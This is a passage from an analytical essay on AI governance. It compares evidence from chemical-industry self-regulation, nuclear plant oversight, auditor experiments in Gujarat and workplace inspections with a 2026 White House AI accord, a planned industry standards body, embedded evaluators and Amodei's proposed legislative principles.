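The best evidence of conscience would be a sacrifice that a company never advertised. Court cases and leaks usually reveal misconduct, as they did at DuPont, but they can also reveal restraint. For example, a lawsuit in 2030 might reveal minutes showing that a board cancelled a profitable model in 2026 because it might help someone make a weapon, and told nobody. The board could not have done this for publicity, although it might still have feared lawsuits.

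It would also help to compare how companies respond to faults that hurt customers and faults that hurt only strangers. Any sensible company will delay a model that deletes its customers' files. If a company delayed a model just as long because it helped criminals attack other people, even though it served customers perfectly, that would be better evidence that the company cares about those people. Anthropic's four months with Mythos are the closest example so far.

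Researchers could also count how often a developer decides doubtful cases in its own favour, such as when test results are unclear or a safety rule has two plausible readings. An honest company should sometimes decide such cases against its own interests. If a developer made twenty of these decisions and all twenty favoured an earlier release, it would be hard to believe that it was only following the evidence. Outsiders would need to see the decisions that led to delays as well as those that led to releases, and companies rarely publish either.

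Dates would be equally informative. For each incident, a developer could publish when its staff first suspected a problem, when its executives knew, and when it told the victim. A company that warned victims within days, even when they were unlikely to find out for themselves, would show more regard for them than one that waited until a journalist asked about the incident. The date on which OpenAI first knew of the Medicare incident would show, better than anything it has said since, whether it was slow to notice the problem or delayed telling the victim.

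## What outside constraint adds and where it fails

Even if AI companies can't be trusted to restrain themselves, outsiders may not restrain them any better. An inspector may know too little about the technology or want a job at the company, and a government may have its own aims. Researchers have measured some of the results of self-regulation, private auditing and state inspection in other industries.

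### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of the American public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% over the 1980s. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so one careless firm could damage them all. In October 1989 the industry's main American trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme of more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt.

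King and Lenox explain in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the rules specified practices but not results. Members had to keep reducing their waste, but a company could arguably comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress. The association could expel a member that persistently broke the rules, but had never done so.

King and Lenox tested the programme using the reports of toxic emissions that American law requires factories to file. Their data covered 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, predicted each facility's emissions from its size and line of business, and then compared how fast members and non-members improved. Members started out dirtier than similar firms and, in the main comparison, improved more slowly. In a second test, King and Lenox tracked the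 same firms as they joined or left and found no significant effect. They were therefore cautious about saying that the programme did harm, but more confident that it had not helped.

The comparison could still mislead if companies joined because their pollution was unusually hard to reduce. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this by using reasons for joining that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. For example, political pressure in New Jersey might make Dow Chemical more likely to join but would not directly change what Dow's plant in Louisiana emits. They studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. On average, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the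 increase offset about four years of that decline.

The size of that effect is uncertain. An earlier version of the study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a smaller sample and found increases of 7–9% in only some of its calculations. But none of these analyses found that the programme made its average member cleaner.

King and Lenox suggest that membership may have acted as a smokescreen. Clean and dirty companies could display the same badge, and after an accident a member could say it had followed accepted practice. Non-members began to improve faster after 1990, perhaps because campaigners and regulators began to focus on them. Across the industry, toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. The law that made factories publish their emissions may have contributed to this fall, though neither study tested that.

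The association later changed the programme, and from 2005 every member needed certification from an independent third party, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*.

### What gave the nuclear operators' institute its force

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. Its teams inspect and grade each plant, and chief executives hear the grades in front of one another. The political scientist Joseph Rees, whose work King and Lenox discuss, judged INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

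INPO belongs to the industry, but a government body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, can shut a plant down. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO has twice passed its assessment of a plant to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. A chief executive who ignored INPO therefore risked a shutdown as well as embarrassment.

Other conditions helped. There were few operators, and government regulation limited competition between them, so a careful company did not lose customers to a careless one. Every operator also knew that another serious accident anywhere might turn the public against them all.

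Like the nuclear operators, AI developers are few and share a reputation, but they compete fiercely, and the United States has no regulator whose regular job is to inspect frontier models and shut down unsafe work. King's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, concludes that effective programmes use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline members, and that they need clear and impartial evaluation. King adds that the more successful programmes often have third parties check compliance.

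### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Third parties can give false reassurance if they depend on the companies they check. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan showed this with an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The state required certain factories to hire a private auditor, who measured their pollution and reported to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its auditor.

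The economists worked with the regulator and 473 factories for two years. About half kept the old system. For the others, the economists assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent a second team to recheck some of their readings. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke, when 59% actually did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory that broke the limit. The factories then cut their pollution, and the dirtiest factories made the largest cuts.

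An auditor might have a financial reason to lie for a client. Suppose a hypothetical auditor expects to earn $20 million from a client over the next ten years, and an unfavorable report would halve her chance of keeping the client. Honesty would then cost her $10 million on average. If a false report has a 5% chance of being discovered, and discovery would cost her $50 million, lying would cost her only $2.5 million on average. But if someone else assigned her clients and rechecked one report in five, honesty would cost her nothing and lying would cost her $10 million on average.

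The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much the random assignment achieved by itself. It also depended on a regulator that could order a factory to close, and without that threat an honest report might have changed nothing.

### What state inspectors can achieve

An experiment in California gives direct evidence that government inspection can improve conduct. The state's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections at random. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 inspected firms with 409 similar firms that the agency could have picked but did not. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012) reports that the inspected firms went on to have 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs.

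More inspection does not always help much, however. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo and her colleagues report that Gujarat's regulator doubled inspections at randomly chosen factories, but those factories complied only slightly better. Inspectors already had a good idea which factories were worst and visited some of them about ten times a year, so they found fewer extreme polluters on the extra visits to random factories.

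A workplace inspector can look for a missing guard rail, and a pollution inspector can put a probe in a chimney. There is no equally settled way to measure whether an AI model is safe, so the California result may overstate how well inspection would work for AI.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. Duball describes it in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* as a decision to stick to self-regulation.

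The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments at length. Each company promised to:

- run "robust internal controls" on its models during training and use, covering dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats;
- give an internal team the power to make sure the controls work;
- have an external auditor or evaluator assess them independently;
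- appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee all this and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

On 3 December the White House announced dates for some of these steps (CNA, 2026). By 31 December the companies are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for the controls in place, and they "will aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance.

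On this timetable, a company can hire its auditor a month before it must have any standards to audit. That might be harmless if the auditor helps improve the standards, but a company could also interview several auditors and hire the one who expects the least.

The accord has the main weaknesses of early Responsible Care. It requires companies to have controls, staff and committees, but sets no standard for how safe a model has to be. The outside auditor is an improvement on self-assessment, but each company chooses its own auditor, as factories did in Gujarat. The board committee receives the auditor's report, and none of the four commitments requires the company to publish it. Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* quotes the AI analyst Gary Marcus, who paraphrased the accord as "We agree not to be regulated".

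The Cato Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, defends the accord, with reservations. It argues that companies can adapt voluntary controls quickly as the technology changes, and that an auditor may find a faulty process before anyone gets hurt. After an accident, the audits would also help a court tell whether a company was reckless or had missed a risk that every other company missed too. Cato supports letting companies choose auditors who need no government licence because, in its view, licensing often works badly.

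The point about courts is good, but it holds only if auditors record what they really think. The evidence from Gujarat is against letting companies choose their own auditors. Companies could still use private auditors if an independent body kept a list of qualified audit firms and assigned them, and the government would not have to license anyone.

### How a public promise could become enforceable

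The Cato Institute thinks the accord might be enforceable mainly because of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. American law forbids deceptive business practices, so the FTC does not need a rule about AI safety to act against a company that breaks a public promise. It has to show that the company made a statement likely to mislead reasonable customers, and that the statement mattered to their decisions.

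If an AI developer told customers that an outside auditor checks its models but had never hired one, the FTC could investigate and obtain an order barring the claim. Breaking the order could lead to large fines. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over broken privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating it.

Punishing broken promises would work less well for the promises that matter most. The FTC would struggle to prove that a company's controls were not "robust", because the accord does not define the word. It may also be unable to show that a promised safeguard against biological weapons influenced someone who bought a subscription for help with spreadsheets. And if the law punishes only broken promises, a cautious lawyer will advise the company to promise less. Anthropic promised less in the thin framework it wrote for California's law.

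The Cato Institute itself sees gaps in the accord. A new developer that never signed would have no obligations under it, unless courts came to treat the accord as the industry's standard of care. Smaller companies had no say in rules that might later bind them. Nobody has said whether a favorable audit protects a company from prosecution, or what penalty an unfavorable one would bring.

### The law already in force

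Some constraints on AI developers are set by law. The EU requires the developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents, and can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. California, New York and Illinois have also legislated on frontier AI. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the California and New York laws require developers to publish a safety framework and an assessment of each frontier model, though New York's takes effect only in January 2027. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, which is very little for a company worth $2 trillion. California's law relies mainly on publicity and does not let the state block a release.

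### The planned Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to create a standards body of their own by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), it would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. By late September, nobody had said how it would enforce its standards.

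The companies took FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves, as their model. But FINRA has powers that a club of companies lacks. A firm that deals in shares with the public generally has to belong to FINRA, so expulsion can put it out of business. FINRA can also fine firms and ban individuals, and a government regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and hears appeals against its decisions.

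The Standards Authority would have no government regulator above it. Stan reports that the companies first wanted federal oversight, but the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the Trump administration. Without federal oversight, a company that disliked a ruling could presumably leave and keep selling its models.

A government supervisor would also help with competition law. King and Lenox point out that this law often stops a trade association from punishing members who break a collective agreement. If the Standards Authority told its members to delay their models and fined those that refused, a court might treat this as rivals conspiring to restrict supply. The authority would have a stronger defence if it acted under a statute and a regulator had approved its rules.

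The table compares these arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who checks the company | Who chooses the checker | What can happen if the company fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | The company itself | The company | Expulsion, which had never happened |
| INPO | Inspection teams from INPO | INPO | Embarrassment before other executives, or a government shutdown |
| Gujarat, old system | A private auditor | The factory | State penalties, if the auditor is honest |
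| Gujarat, experiment | A private auditor, with some readings rechecked | The researchers, at random | State penalties |
| White House accord | An internal team and an outside auditor | The company | Bad publicity, and perhaps an FTC case |
| Standards Authority | Auditors that it certifies | Not announced | Not announced |

### Embedded evaluators and who pays them

Embedded evaluators could see how a company trains and tests its models from day to day, whereas an auditor who visits once a year sees what the company has prepared for her. Amodei argued in September that embedded evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In his November essay, he reports that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

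Amodei compares the evaluators Anthropic invites to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Karpf replies that the government requires banks to have supervisors, and that the threat of heavy fines gives those supervisors their influence. Anthropic invites its evaluators and can ask them to leave. Karpf thinks the arrangement would be closer to Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, an auditor that earned large fees from the company it was supposed to check.

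He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise junior jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who does similar work beside Anthropic's staff for a fifth of that will eventually apply to join them, so she may avoid annoying people who could hire her. If she earns the same as they do, the money may come from funders who have also invested in the company.

AI developers can afford to fund independent evaluators. If five developers each paid $20 million a year into a common fund, it could employ 250 evaluators at $400,000 each. A body independent of the companies could assign evaluators to companies, rotate them regularly and make them wait two years before joining a company they had evaluated. This would copy the main features of the Gujarat experiment. Companies could set up such a fund voluntarily, but only a law could stop one of them from withdrawing after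 a bad report.

Evaluators also need to be able to tell the public what they find. An opinion article in Financial Express accepts that an evaluator should not publish instructions for misusing a model, but argues that the company should not decide what stays secret. It proposes that evaluators control their own conclusions, companies can correct factual errors, and an independent security expert decides what to withhold. The public version would state the conclusion, explain any omissions and record any serious disagreement. This would keep dangerous details secret without letting a company hide that its model had failed.

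### Amodei's legislative principles and Karpf's reply

In November, Amodei proposed that Congress turn several of these voluntary practices into law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out his five principles, which would apply only to frontier companies:

- **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model when they start to train it or use it internally, as well as when they release it, and would report serious incidents.
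- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait.
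- **Pacing.** An agency would set thresholds of capability, and a company could not train or deploy a model beyond one unless its safety had improved to match.

Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to stay liable in court even if they have followed the rules. In June his company had proposed that a federal law override state laws on the safety matters it covered, so its position has moved towards more regulation.

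These principles go well beyond the accord, because a regulator could stop a company from doing something profitable. Much would depend on the details, and Amodei gives no figures for the thresholds. thezvi supports mandatory risk reports but thinks a determined company could probably game any requirement. Others think the proposals are too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

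Karpf had objected in September to letting Amodei set the terms at all. He believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he says, but he thinks so much money distorts good intentions in predictable ways. In his view, the September proposals all benefited Anthropic, which had already adopted many of the practices it wanted to impose on others, and the company could revise them whenever they became inconvenient.

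The November essay answers part of this, since Anthropic could not revise a federal law by itself. The essay is also hard to reconcile with Karpf's claim that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. But his point about who sets the terms still holds. A legislator who starts from Amodei's five principles will argue about whether the waiting period should be 60 days or 90, and may never consider a principle that Amodei left out. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the FTC, who thinks the agency could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm. Enforcing existing law would not require Congress to agree on a new one.

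### Capture and the cartel charge

Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, suspects, as David Sacks does, that Amodei's plan would encourage it. According to Freedom Bunker, Le Pogam thinks companies with large legal teams would write the rules and then use them to keep new competitors out.

The legal costs may matter less than these critics suggest. An audit that costs $10 million a year could ruin a small start-up, but Amodei would exempt small companies, and a company with enough money to train a frontier model can also afford auditors.

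The cartel charge is more serious. A cartel is a group of rivals who agree to limit what they sell so that customers pay more. An agreement to release models more slowly could have that effect, whatever its purpose, because each company could charge more for its existing model while customers waited. This is a good reason for a public agency, rather than the companies, to set any limit on the pace of releases and publish its reasons.

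It also helps to ask whom each rule would hurt. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would mostly slow the leading company and give the others time to catch up. A leading company would want a cartel to do the opposite. A rule that only the largest companies could satisfy, such as a security standard requiring a custom-built data centre, would deserve more suspicion.

Companies can also influence who regulates them. The Los Angeles Times recalls that in 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, who then ran a cryptocurrency exchange, asked Congress to put a small, underfunded agency in charge of his industry instead of a larger one known for being aggressive. The newspaper sees a similar risk in OpenAI's proposal to give the main role in AI oversight to a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, because nearly every AI company belongs to a consortium that the institute runs.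 These memberships are a reason to examine the unit's budget, staff and legal powers before relying on it, though they don't prove that companies control the institute.

### Regulators who act late or know too little

Regulation usually arrives after the damage. Doctors identified black lung in coal miners in the mid-1800s, but the Los Angeles Times notes that the federal government began controlling the coal dust that causes it only in 1969. Amodei himself says that laws take time and AI moves fast, so he wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime.

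Regulators can also see a problem and fail to act. Before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, its supervisors at the Federal Reserve had found serious weaknesses in how it managed risk. They had the access and legal powers that Amodei wants for evaluators and regulators, but they did not make the bank fix the problems in time.

Regulators' lack of knowledge may be harder to fix in AI than in banking. Most of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, and an agency paying government salaries will struggle to hire them. A badly informed regulator could ban a harmless model and approve a dangerous one. It could also certify a useless test, and companies would then stop looking for a better one.

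These problems affect some rules more than others. An agency needs a lot of expertise to decide whether a model is safe, but much less to check whether a company reported a break-in within three days, let its evaluators into a meeting or waited 60 days. Governments can start with rules that are easier to check while they learn how to write rules that require judging a model's safety.

### Governments with motives of their own

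Le Pogam also objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who would have the power to switch it off. The US government's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, after a dispute over military use of Claude, lends this objection some support. An administration that could block any training run on safety grounds could use the same power to punish a company for refusing some other demand.

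The Cato Institute thinks the accord already carries this danger because it does not define what counts as a failure, which penalties the government can impose or how much evidence the government needs. Officials could therefore pressure a company they disliked and ignore the same conduct at one they favoured. The institute cites Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and the government's use of export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

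On this view, a vague voluntary arrangement can give officials more arbitrary power than a detailed law would. A law could require the agency to publish its thresholds, give written reasons for blocking a model and defend them before a judge. A company that met the published conditions could then challenge an official who punished it for something else. Judges would need some technical help, and an appeal over a delay of weeks might take months.

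Letting several governments enforce rules also reduces the danger. If the US government ignored a favoured company's broken promises, California or the EU could still act. Overlapping rules are expensive and sometimes contradictory, as companies complain, and each additional regulator could block a model for a bad reason. But if Congress gave a single federal agency sole authority over frontier AI, a company would only have to win over that agency, and a president who controlled it could decide alone which companies had to obey the rules.
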